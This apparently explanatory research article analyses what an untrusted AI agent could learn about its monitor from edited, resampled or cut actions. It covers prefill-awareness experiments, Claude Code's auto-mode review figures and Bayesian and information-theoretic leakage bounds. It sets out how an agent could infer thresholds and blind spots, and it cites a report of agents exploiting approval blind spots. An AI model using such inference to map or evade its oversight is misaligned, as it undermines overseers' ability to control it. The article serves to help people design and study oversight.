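# What visible edits and resamples reveal to an untrusted model about its monitor

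## What does a model see when its action is edited or resampled?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task on a computer by running commands, reading each result and deciding what to run next. Some agents work under a *monitor*, a person, program or other model that checks the agent's actions and can intervene. An intervention may leave traces that the agent can read afterwards. The agent could learn from them, for example, how suspicious an action must look before the monitor reacts, or how often anyone checks.

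This question matters most for an *untrusted model*, one whose overseers do not assume that it shares their aims. Such a model may still be perfectly well behaved. Researchers have proposed that overseers replace an untrusted model's suspicious actions or have the model generate them again. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the building blocks of methods for controlling untrusted models. An *edit* replaces all or part of an action with content the model did not write. A *resample* discards the action and has the same model produce another, which often differs from the first because language models choose their words partly by chance. Either one is a *visible intervention* if it leaves a sign in what the model can later read or observe.

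### The agent, its record and its monitor

An agent asked to tidy a company's shared drive might take a hundred steps, such as listing the folders and comparing two that look alike. The model retains nothing between steps. The software around it records the request, the actions and their results, and normally sends the whole record back before each new step. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, calls the interface "stateless" for this reason. It adds that earlier messages under the model's name need not come from the model, because the programmer can write them. The agent therefore relies on a record of its own actions that someone else keeps and can alter.

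Many models write out some reasoning before they act, but that document doesn't always include their reasoning from earlier turns. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, newer Claude models can reread it by default, while the interface strips it out for older ones. An agent that can reread why it did something has more to compare an edit against.

Before an action runs, the monitor gives it a *suspicion score*, say from 0 to 100, and intervenes if the score reaches the *suspicion threshold*. A lower threshold lets less harm through but stops more harmless work. A *blind spot* is a kind of harmful action that the monitor usually fails to flag.

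Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a monitor of roughly this sort. In its "auto mode", a second model reviews the riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several paid plans would start in this mode from August 14. The review has two stages. A quick filter, instructed to err toward blocking, runs first, and a slower check with written reasoning reconsiders whatever the filter flags. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% for the filter alone to 17% for both stages. The 17% is a rough figure because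 it comes from so few cases, but any threshold trades false alarms against misses. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined shared a blind spot, in which the reviewing model identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

An overseer may supplement the monitor with an *audit*, a closer check of selected actions that takes more resources and is often done by a person. The *audit budget* is the number of audits the overseer can carry out in a given period. A study that Anthropic commissioned suggests that careful attention runs out quickly. In the study, 1,053 paid testers saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. They refused it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for auto mode, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment with none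 of their own code at stake, which may have made them careless. Even so, a person who approves every request without checking it is hardly auditing, so an overseer who wants careful audits will have to choose a few actions to audit.

### One step, four records

At step 40, the tidying agent proposes deleting a folder named "Invoices 2019 copy" because it thinks the folder is a duplicate. It intends no harm and may well be right, but the monitor can't tell and scores the action above the threshold. What the agent can learn from this depends on what the overseer does to the record.

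Suppose the monitor replaces the deletion with a move to an archive folder, and the record keeps both commands. The agent can see that something intervened, which action it changed, and what it substituted. The agent still has to infer the rule behind the edit, because a single pair of commands doesn't show whether the monitor reacted to the deletion, the word "invoices" or the number of files.

Claude Code comes close to this case, although its monitor blocks actions instead of rewriting them. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its command, with an instruction to look for a safer way. It then tries again with its first attempt still in the record, which amounts to a resample that the agent can see. The agent also gets a reason, which Anthropic says names the matched rule in most sessions. The number of refusals an agent can collect is limited, because an ordinary session goes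 back to asking the user after three in a row or twenty in total.

In the second version, the record holds only the replacement. The agent reads that it moved the folder to the archive, and nothing shows that someone else wrote that line. It can learn more only by noticing things that don't match. If its reasoning for step 40 survives, a decision to delete the folder now comes directly before a command to move it. If it wrote a to-do list to a file at the start, the list says to delete the folder, but the folder is in the archive. A careless overseer can produce the opposite mismatch by changing the command that runs but not the record, so that the agent remembers deleting the folder and then finds it. Wang and colleagues use the term *prefill awareness* for a model's ability to tell its own earlier output from text that someone else inserted or altered. They found it in several leading models,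 though to widely varying degrees, and they warn that a model with this ability might gain information about the oversight it is under.

Outside developers cannot always arrange this second version on Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a rule under which the interface checks that everything before a block of the model's reasoning is unchanged since the model wrote that block. If a developer has changed an earlier message, the request fails unless the developer chooses to let it through without the affected reasoning. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since August 31, 2026 on four other models. Anthropic wants to stop people from extracting the reasoning to train competing models, a purpose unrelated to monitors.

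The rule does affect what traces an edit leaves, depending on when the edit is made. If an overseer goes back at step 60 and rewrites step 40, the agent loses its reasoning for the steps in between, and twenty actions with no reasoning behind them may be a sign of the edit. If the overseer edits step 40 before step 41, there is no later reasoning to lose, so the check should find nothing wrong under the rule as Anthropic documents it. However, Anthropic's guide tells developers to send an agent's tool calls back unchanged, which leaves little room for such edits. The check compares what the developer sent, so changes that Anthropic's own servers make to the model's view of the conversation do not trigger it.

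In the third version, the monitor discards the deletion and asks the agent again from the same record. This time the agent proposes to list the folder's contents first, and the monitor allows it. Nothing in the record looks unusual to the agent, because every word is its own. If the monitor also discarded the reasoning behind the deletion, no stated intention contradicts the new action. The remaining evidence is indirect. Command results often include the time of day, so the agent may see that a step that usually takes five seconds took twelve, but a busy disk can cause the same delay. A running count of text would probably not help. Two older Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, receive an update after each command on how much of their context window they have used, but a discarded draft takes up none of it. Over a long task, an agent might notice that it keeps choosing the cautious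 option, but it would need a good idea of what it normally does to find that odd.

In the fourth version, the overseer cuts step 40 and its result, so the agent reads step 39 followed by step 41. The agent may notice the gap, or it may find the folder in the archive with no record of putting it there. However, cuts are also routine. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears the oldest command results once a record passes a set length, by default 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). It keeps the three most recent results and leaves a placeholder in each gap so that the model can tell something was there. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes another feature, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the older part of the conversation. OpenAI's version carries the earlier material forward in an encrypted item that people are not meant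 to read. An agent that finds a gap in its record therefore has an ordinary explanation for it, which will usually be correct.

### How much a sign is worth

A pause or a gap is weak evidence, and there is a standard way to work out how far weak evidence should move a belief. Someone draws a coin from a box that holds one ordinary coin and one with heads on both sides, tosses it, and gets heads. The two-headed coin always lands heads and the ordinary coin does so half the time, so the result is twice as likely with the two-headed coin. The odds started at 1 to 1 and are now 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. This is Bayes' rule. For two hypotheses $A$ and $B$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

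$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

Five heads in a row bring the odds to 32 to 1. A single tail settles the matter the other way.

The same calculation works for the pause at step 40. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent estimates that one step in twenty involves a redraw, and that a long pause follows 80% of redraws and 10% of ordinary steps. A long pause is then eight times as likely after a redraw, so seeing one raises the odds of a redraw from 1 to 19 to 8 to 19, or a probability of about 30%. The agent has good reason to raise its estimate, but a redraw is still less likely than an ordinary step.

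The unit for this kind of learning is the *bit*, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Before the toss, the question of which coin came out of the box is worth exactly one bit. A tail supplies all of it. A head leaves the chances at two thirds and one third, an uncertainty of 0.92 bits, and so supplies only 0.08. Heads will come up three times in four, so on average one toss yields

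$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 0.08+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 1\approx 0.31\text{ bits.}$$

*Leakage* is the information, measured in bits, that the agent gains about the monitor from observing the interventions, beyond what the agent already knew. For example, Anthropic publishes the default rules of its auto mode, so a refusal that names one of them adds little for a model that has already read the list. Bits measure the amount of information but not its importance. Learning whether anybody audits deletions gives an attacker at most one bit, but that bit could be more useful than many bits about how the monitor treats file names.

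### When leakage matters

The number of bits is the most that a perfect reasoner could extract from the signs. Leakage matters in practice only if five conditions hold.

1. The agent notices the change.
2. It attributes the change to a monitor.
3. It draws a correct inference about how the monitor works.
4. It keeps the result, or passes it on.
5. It is disposed to use it.

The tidying agent could fail at any of them. It might find the folder in the archive and assume a colleague moved it. It might recognise that a monitor intervened but conclude that invoices are off limits, when the monitor had objected to the deletion. Its conclusion may also be lost with the record when the task ends. But it may survive, because Claude models can keep notes in memory files outside the conversation, and Anthropic describes an automatic warning that prompts the model to save what it needs before old results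 disappear.

People disagree most about the disposition condition. When Anthropic described how it built auto mode, it listed a model pursuing its own goal as a possible cause of dangerous actions, but wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. A model may not need such a goal, though, because persistence in its assigned task may be enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model working for long periods can learn an approval system's blind spots and exploit them to complete its task.

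The chances of meeting these conditions probably rise together, because a more capable model is likely to be better at noticing, attributing and inferring. Giving each condition an even chance and multiplying, which yields about 3%, would be right only if the conditions were independent. Later sections test the conditions, beginning with whether a model notices an unannounced edit.

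## If an edit is not announced, can a model still notice it?

Leading models recognise some of the text that other people have written into their side of a conversation, and far more of it when asked to look. Researchers test this by inserting a few words or a whole reply and checking whether the model treats the text as its own. The tidying agent is in much the same position as these models when its record shows only the command that moved the folder. None of these experiments includes a monitor, so they are better evidence of whether an agent would notice a change than of what it would conclude from it.

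### Detecting a change and drifting back

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests. Their main test uses low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. If someone inserts a plan to seize power and the model objects, the objection may come from its safety training, so it reveals little about whether the model knows who wrote the plan. Questions about taste in games avoid this problem. The researchers asked the model 1,527 questions, each in seven wordings, and kept those it always answered the same way, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

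They then inserted text favouring the option the model likes less, using three set-ups. In the first, the text was an unfinished passage of reasoning. In the second, it was roughly the first 25 words of the answer, cut off mid-sentence so that the model had to continue it. In the third, it was a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final answer. The third set-up is the closest match to an edited action in an agent's record, because the agent later reads the edit as something it has already done.

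Afterwards the researchers asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and counted the answer "not me" as *detection*. They counted it as *resistance* if the model's final answer moved away from the inserted position, whether or not the model realised that anything was wrong. Opus 4.5 did the two things in quite different proportions:

| Where the text went | Detected | Detected, but kept to the inserted answer | Not detected, but moved away from the inserted answer |
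|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never mistook text it had written for altered text. A model's *balanced accuracy* is the average of its accuracy on altered cases and its accuracy on untouched cases, and guessing gives 50%. Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy ranged from 55% for an earlier reply (the average of 9% and 100%) to 68% for reasoning.

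Even with averages this modest, a detection is strong evidence if the detector never gives false alarms. If Opus 4.5 answers "not me" about an earlier reply, somebody has almost certainly changed it. A long task may also contain many edits. If the chances were independent, an agent with a 9% chance of catching each edit would catch at least one of ten edits with probability $1-0.91^{10}$, or about 61%. The true figure should be lower, because edits by the same monitor will tend to resemble each other, so the chances probably aren't independent.

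A model can resist an edit without detecting it, and this can look like a change of mind. In one trial, the researchers inserted a reply praising manicured lawns. Opus 4.5 then chose a wildflower garden, explaining that its first answer had leaned toward what people conventionally value. It had returned to its own preference but treated the inserted reply as something it had said. The tidying agent could likewise propose the deletion again at step 41 without suspecting an edit.

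Weaker models often recover in this way too. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine open-weight models (which anyone can download) while the models worked on maths, science and logic problems. The models usually reached the right answer even after the researchers inserted a false statement or a paragraph of Wikipedia. Short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", played a large part in this. A model can apparently repair its reasoning this way without checking where the mistake came from.

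Detection, by contrast, depends heavily on the question. For the figures in the table, the question mentioned tampering and the model had to answer immediately. Detection fell in every set-up when Wang and colleagues left tampering out of the question. When they let Opus 4.5 reason before answering, or described how such insertions work, its balanced accuracy on earlier replies rose from near chance to around 70%. Under the strongest prompting they tried, it detected 95% of inserted reasoning. Warning the model at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points. An agent that has read about its monitor may be more like the warned model than the unwarned one.

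### What gives the text away

For Claude models, the main clue is style. In the results so far, the tested model had written the inserted text at the researchers' request. Wang and colleagues also had other models rephrase the text without changing its argument, which multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it by about 4.7. That would raise a detection rate of 35% to roughly 70%. The odds rose about 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5 and not at all for Gemini 3 Flash. Since a person or another model usually writes the edit, the results for rephrased text probably better predict how Claude models would respond to it.

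Inserted text is much harder to catch when its style is convincing. When the researchers gave the model that wrote the insertions five of Opus 4.5's ordinary answers to imitate, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for the other two set-ups. An agent's actions may offer less style to recognise, since a one-line command to move a folder could come from almost anyone, but this is an inference because these trials used prose.

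Resistance depended on whether the inserted text went against the model's preference, and this held for all eight models in the preference test. Style made almost no difference. A monitor that imitates the agent's style perfectly might therefore avoid detection, but the agent might still return to its original plan.

Some of the high detection rates are due in large part to how the researchers inserted the text. Outsiders cannot write into the hidden reasoning of closed models such as Opus 4.5, so Wang and colleagues put the reasoning in the visible reply, behind a tag that marks it as thought. They then had another model classify the reasons Opus 4.5 gave for its detections. For inserted reasoning, 97% of the explanations mentioned an odd structure, mostly this tag, which Opus 4.5 rarely produces when answering a casual question. The 95% figure may therefore not carry over to edits to the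 model's actual reasoning.

Other clues came from the testing software. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for running such tests, had added hidden tags to some messages when it reloaded them from a file. People reading the transcript in the usual viewer could not see the tags, but Opus 4.5 could, and it sometimes cited them as its reason for disowning a message. Removing the tags shifted its answers on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. An overseer's software could leave similar marks without the overseer noticing.

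Models also judge authorship by whether the work turned out well. In a test on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, several models claimed successful solutions more readily than failed ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a solution that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." This bias could help conceal an edit, because the agent has less reason to question who wrote the monitor's replacement if it works.

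Wang and colleagues obtained a much higher figure from a test without a control group. They gave models 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something plainly wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights to an outside server. Each model continued the transcript and then said whether it had written the earlier part. Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of the transcripts. Measuring its false alarm rate would have required transcripts in which Opus 4.5 itself had done such things, and those are hard to obtain. Without them, we can't tell whether Opus 4.5 recognized that the transcripts weren't its own or would deny writing any transcript that showed misbehavior.

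The SWE-bench test did have a control group, and it showed this problem in Claude Opus 4.6, which answered "not me" about almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Its balanced accuracy was therefore only 54% under the basic question, but it reached 86% when the question explained how insertions work and what to look for. Opus 4.5 scored 80% on the same coding transcripts under the basic question but 52% on everyday chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on coding and 74% on chats. An overseer therefore can't use a model's score on one kind of work to predict its score on another.

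### When nobody asks

Nobody normally asks a working agent who wrote its last reply. Wang and colleagues gave every model the same material and compared what it could detect when asked with what it mentioned unprompted. They took 198 conversations from public collections and made several copies of each. In most copies, they replaced one of the assistant's replies with text from another source, usually another model. Fourteen models rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that someone had inserted or edited the reply.

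The researchers summarised the ratings with the *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen replaced reply as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original, counting a tie as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly scores 1. Opus 4.6 did best with 0.80. GPT-4o scored 0.43, so it tended to rate the originals as more suspicious. The original replies came from the public collections, not from the tested models, so the scores measure how well a model can tell that a reply doesn't fit its surroundings. An agent might notice a clumsy edit in the same way.

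A model can recognise that a reply is foreign without knowing which part is. Opus 4.6 was second worst at pointing to the inserted sentences, while GPT-4o-mini was the best despite an AUROC of only 0.36. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly judged that a reply came from a different source but identified only one of its 13 inserted sentences. An agent with the same weakness might realise that someone had edited a long script without being able to find the changed line.

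The researchers then gave the models the same conversations and asked them only to continue. Fewer than 1% of any model's continuations mentioned tampering, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned it. One conversation, about how to cope with a Holocaust denier, contained a stray reply about a programming tool called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the likelihood of tampering at 100 when asked about that reply. When asked only to continue the conversation, it carried on with the original subject and did not mention the interruption.

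A model that says nothing about an edit may not have noticed it, or it may have noticed and seen no reason to comment. An untrusted model could also have a reason to keep quiet. An overseer who waits for the model to complain will therefore learn little about whether it noticed.

The newest models in these experiments, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, are behind the current frontier, and the other studies discussed below used even older ones. Among Claude models, the AUROC rose from 0.52 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.71 for Sonnet 4 and 0.80 for Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's, it rose from 0.43 for GPT-4o to 0.66 for GPT-5.2. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Today's leading models are probably better at noticing edits than the models tested here. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers measure this ability before they release a model.

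### Checking the text against an intention

A model may be able to recognise text it didn't write, even without stylistic clues, by comparing it with what it had been about to write. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether they had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, the models typically called it an accident.

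Lindsey then added the pattern associated with "bread" to the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes, for the text before the forced answer. The model now accepted the word as intentional more often, and even made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the same pattern after the answer had no similar effect. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested. These results suggest that the models were relying on some trace of an earlier intention, not just judging that "bread" was an odd thing to say.

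An agent that retains nothing between steps might still be able to make this comparison. If nobody has changed the text before step 40, the agent should compute much the same activations when it rereads that text as it did the first time. Any intention those activations contained would then be available to it again.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar ability in Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They asked it to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and asked it to report whether someone else had written that beginning. The model could often tell. The researchers then replaced its stored activations for the question with those for a question that asked about haggis directly. They did the same for four other topics, and in four of the five cases the model's probability of reporting an insertion fell below 1%.

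The overwriting worked even after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. Llama apparently compared its answer with its intention only when it had to give that verdict. If other models work the same way, then in many of the cases where a model continued without mentioning an edit, it may never have checked for one. An untrusted model that wonders about its monitor might still ask itself whether its text was edited.

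Small changes to long or untidy text seem to be hard to catch, even for a model that is looking for them. In preliminary experiments on DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, researchers told the models that someone might alter their reasoning, and then altered it. When the researchers replaced a sentence in a maths solution with "I'm a pirate!", R1 reported a change 42% of the time and GPT-OSS only 1%. The low figure for GPT-OSS may partly reflect confusion, because the researchers struggled to make it understand that anyone could alter its reasoning. When they only rephrased a sentence, both models identified it about as often as they would have by chance. The models' reasoning is full of repetitions and false starts, so one more oddity doesn't stand out. They were more likely to notice a change that affected their decision or contradicted the user's instructions.

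*Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman et al., NeurIPS 2025 workshop) tested models on an easier task, in which they knew there was a change to find. Six models each wrote stories, the same model or another one changed part of each story, and the original writer had to identify the changed part. Across 36,000 stories, the models consistently did better than chance, though how much better depended on which model wrote the story and which changed it. They did worse on longer stories, and worst when the change was near the beginning or end. An agent's record of a hundred steps may be far longer than a story, and the agent isn't told that it contains an edit.

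### Noticing foreign text without suspecting a monitor

The tidying agent could recognise that it didn't write the command at step 40 but not know who did. It might suspect the user, the developer, a bug, another agent or a safety test. The experiments mostly don't test whether a model can tell these apart. When Wang and colleagues asked models to name the source of a replaced reply, the choices included another model and a human editor, but none distinguished a monitor from anyone else with access to the text.

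A model can even disown a reply while denying that anyone interfered with it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) gave 1,085 harmful requests to ten open-weight models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and forced each answer to begin as if the model were happy to help. They then asked the question from Lindsey's experiment, whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. When the forced opening changed whether the model refused, the models still claimed an average of 25.3% of the responses as intended. None of the models was reliable, and even Qwen3-14B, which best separated forced from natural responses, claimed 12.7% of the forced ones.

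In a separate version, the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the response. Three of the Qwen models, including Qwen3-14B, almost always answered no, whether or not anyone had. Qwen3-14B thus usually said both that it hadn't meant the response and that nobody had tampered with it. Training models to answer the question about intentions correctly could improve their answers to that question, but it did not improve their answers about tampering.

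These results may not transfer to a monitor's edits. When the models disowned a response, they mostly appealed to safety or to their rules about refusing. Nguyen and colleagues weakened the internal pattern behind refusals in six of the models, and the difference between how often they claimed natural and forced responses as their own almost disappeared. Removing a random pattern often reduced the difference too, so refusal is probably not the whole mechanism. But much of the apparent self-recognition seems to be the model knowing that it doesn't help with such requests. A monitor usually makes the opposite kind of change, replacing something suspicious with something harmless, and a harmless command gives the agent no such reason to disown it.

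Opus 4.5 also tended to blame itself or the question when the stakes were higher. Wang and colleagues repeated their test with questions about ethics and about traits such as seeking power. When they inserted reasoning for the answer it would normally reject, its resistance rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. When it resisted, it almost never said that someone else had written the text. In one trial, an inserted reply argued that waking a niece for school was immoral. Opus 4.5 reversed the verdict and blamed the first one on its own overthinking. An agent that mistakes an edit for its own error learns nothing about its monitor from it.

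### Why a resample should be harder to notice

None of these experiments included a resample, so any comparison with edits is an inference. A resampled action is the model's own writing, so it lacks the foreign style that raised detection most in Claude models.

Asvin G. and Lindsey provide some indirect support. They measured how uncertain a model is about the next word as it reads, and found that each of five large models was more confident when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's answers to the same questions. By that measure, a resampled action should look familiar to the model.

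However, a model's own words can still surprise it. The researchers took openings that Llama had written for one question, such as the haggis question, and attached them to the more open question about any food. Llama was less certain about how to continue than when the opening followed its original question. A resample could have a similar effect if it leaves the agent with an action it would rarely have chosen. Asvin G. and Lindsey used short, simple questions, and they do not know how this recognition works in agents, whose records mix their own words with long command output.

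The more strongly an agent favored its first choice, the more it could infer from such a surprise. Suppose the tidying agent correctly predicts that it would propose the deletion in 95 draws out of 100, and that any monitor on this step would reject every deletion. The agent would end up with some other action 5% of the time without a monitor and every time with one, so another action is 20 times as likely under a monitor. If the agent started with odds of 1 to 19 that a monitor was present, seeing another action raises them to 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%. If it would have chosen deletion only half the time, the odds rise only to 2 to 19, or about 10%.

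## What do an edit and its absence reveal about the monitor's threshold and blind spots?

Even if the tidying agent notices an edit and correctly attributes it to a monitor, the edit reveals little about that monitor, because lenient monitors make edits too. How much the agent can learn depends on how differently two plausible monitors would have treated the same action.

### A strict monitor and a lax one

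In a hypothetical example, an agent faces one of two monitors that differ only in their suspicion threshold. The strict one edits 60% of borderline actions and the lax one edits 10% (both rates are invented). The agent knows these rates, thinks it is equally likely to face either monitor, and has just proposed a borderline action.

If the agent sees an edit, Bayes' rule multiplies its even odds by 60/10, because the strict monitor edits such actions 60% of the time and the lax one 10%. The odds become 6 to 1 in favour of the strict monitor, a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. If the action goes through untouched, the agent uses the rates at which the monitors leave such actions alone, 40% for the strict one and 90% for the lax one. The odds of "strict" become 4 to 9, and its probability falls to 4/13, or about 31%.

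The agent's belief had to fall at least a little when no edit appeared. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on probability, gives the general rule that if seeing a sign would make a hypothesis more likely, then not seeing it must make the hypothesis less likely. The two shifts, weighted by their probabilities, must balance. The agent expects an edit 35% of the time, halfway between 10% and 60%, and $0.35\times 0.857+0.65\times 0.308=0.5$, its starting belief. Seeing no edit moves the agent's belief less than seeing one because it is the more likely outcome here.

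To turn this into bits, we need the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question when the probability of "yes" is $p$:

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit at even odds, 0.59 bits after an edit and 0.89 bits after an untouched action. The average leakage from one observation is therefore

$$1-(0.35\times 0.59+0.65\times 0.89)\approx 0.21\text{ bits.}$$

Two untouched borderline actions nearly cancel the evidence from one edit, since $6\times\tfrac{4}{9}\times\tfrac{4}{9}\approx 1.2$. After ten borderline actions, the agent's best guess about whether the monitor is strict or lax would be right about 97% of the time, provided the monitor judged each action independently. A real monitor probably wouldn't, because whatever leads it to pass one deletion will often lead it to pass the next, so ten similar actions should usually reveal less than this. No series can yield more than one bit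 about strict versus lax, because the agent started with only one bit of uncertainty. The agent can learn more if it wants the exact threshold. If it thinks a hundred values are equally likely, it starts with 6.6 bits of uncertainty.

### The most that one observation can carry

The bookkeeping behind these figures comes from research on computer programs that give away secrets through their outputs. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, puts it as a slogan: initial uncertainty equals information leaked plus remaining uncertainty. Write $M$ for the type of monitor, $O$ for what the agent observes and $H$ for uncertainty in bits. If the agent can tell $k$ different outcomes apart, then

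$$\text{leakage}=H(M)-H(M\mid O)=H(O)-H(O\mid M)\le H(O)\le\log_2 k$$

The middle expression gives the same number. It takes how unpredictable the observation is and subtracts how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew the monitor. In the example, whether an edit occurs has 0.93 bits of uncertainty, but 0.72 of those come from the monitors' own inconsistency in handling borderline actions, which leaves 0.21. The final step holds because $k$ outcomes are hardest to predict when they are equally likely, so an observation with two outcomes can carry at most one bit, and one with eight outcomes at most three.

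Most observations reveal much less than the limit. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that an ordinary program reaches the limit only if the secret completely determines the output and every output is equally likely. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives an example in which the outputs are far from equally likely. A login screen either accepts or rejects a password, so the limit is one bit. But if the password is a random 64-bit string, any one guess will almost certainly fail, and the average leakage is about $3.5\times 10^{-18}$ bits.

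A well-behaved agent is in a similar but milder position. Claude Code's two-stage review blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's sample. Since $h(0.004)\approx 0.04$, an agent doing similar work could learn at most about 0.04 bits per action, on average, from whether the review blocked it, or about 4 bits over a hundred actions. This limit doesn't include what the agent could learn from the reason given with a block.

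Average leakage can also mislead an overseer. Smith compares two programs that handle the same random secret. With a 64-bit secret, the first program prints the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise prints almost nothing useful, for an average leak of 8.2 bits. The second always prints the last 9 bits, so it leaks more on average. But an observer of the first program learns the entire secret at least one time in eight, while an observer of the second still has to guess 55 bits. A monitor that rarely intervenes but quotes its full rule whenever it does would resemble the first program.

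For this reason Smith prefers to measure how much an observation improves the chance of guessing the secret in one try. In the strict-and-lax example, the agent's best guess is "strict" after an edit and "lax" after no edit. It would be right $0.35\times 0.857+0.65\times 0.692=75\%$ of the time, compared with 50% before the observation, which seems a much larger gain than one would expect from 0.21 bits.

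This way of counting also has an upper limit. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes the "miracle" theorem, which applies to any way of scoring what an observer does with its knowledge, provided no score is negative. For these two monitors, it implies that one observation can multiply the agent's expected score by at most 1.5. An overseer could use this bound without knowing what the agent would do with the information. But the bound doesn't directly apply to an agent that would lose something if caught, because some of its scores would be negative.

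### Why the replacement can reveal more than the edit

An agent that can read the replacement also knows that an edit took place, so it learns at least as much from the text as from the bare fact of an edit, and often more. For example, the edit at step 40 could have come from a rule about deletions, invoices or the number of files. If the deletion broke all three rules, knowing only that an edit took place doesn't help the agent work out which one caused it.

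Now suppose the monitor keeps as much of the original action as its rule allows. It replaces the action with a move to the archive if the rule forbids deletion, with tidying a different folder if the rule concerns invoices, and with deleting a small batch if the rule limits the number of files. The agent can then identify the rule from the replacement. If it had thought all three rules equally likely, it gains $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, on top of what it learned from the fact that an edit occurred. If the monitor had inserted the same command in every case, such as one that lists the folder's contents, the command's text would have given the agent no further information.

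The $\log_2 k$ limit isn't much use for text, because so many texts are possible. A command of 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a formal ceiling of about 330 bits, but nearly all of that is irrelevant to the monitor, since the task dictates most of any sensible command. Counting the monitors that would have written noticeably different replacements gives a better estimate. The parts the monitor left unchanged are also informative. If it changed the verb in a command but kept the folder's name, the name was probably acceptable.

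A resample usually reveals less than an edit, because the monitor only passes or rejects the action. If the rejected draft stays in the record, the agent can see one action that reached the threshold and one that did not. If the draft is removed, the agent sees only an action that passed, like almost every other action in its record.

### An agent that doesn't know its own score

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows its action was borderline. The agent can read the action, but it has to guess the suspicion score that the monitor assigned.

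An agent learns less from each observation if it doesn't know its action's score. Suppose it thinks every threshold from 0 to 100 is equally likely and knows that its action scored exactly 50. An edit means the threshold is in the lower half of the range, and no edit means it is in the upper half, so the agent learns one bit either way. If it thinks every score is equally likely too, it learns only 0.28 bits on average from seeing whether the action was edited.

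The drop in average leakage is steeper for the strict and lax monitors, from 0.21 bits to 0.02. If the agent believes its action is equally likely to look innocuous, borderline or blatant, and both monitors pass everything innocuous and edit everything blatant, then the strict monitor edits 53% of such actions and the lax one 37%. Because an edit may now mean only that the action looked blatant, it raises the probability that the monitor is strict to 59% instead of 86%. An untouched action lowers that probability to 42% instead of 31%.

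An agent can also be confident about its score and wrong. The tidying agent meant no harm, so it might assume that its deletion looked innocuous. If a lax monitor found the deletion alarming and edited it, the agent would wrongly take the edit as strong evidence that the monitor was very strict. An overseer who wants a safe estimate should assume that the agent predicts its scores well, which may be realistic if the monitor is a similar model.

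### What silence could mean

Another reason an untouched action tells the agent less than an edit is that so many things can produce it. The monitor may have missed the problem, noticed it and judged the action tolerable, never checked, or recorded the action for later review. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of how to detect agents that are about to disclose confidential information, recommends giving a detector a low threshold for referring an action to a reviewer and a higher one for halting the agent. Under such a system, an action could raise suspicion, satisfy the reviewer and go ahead, and the agent might see only an ordinary result.

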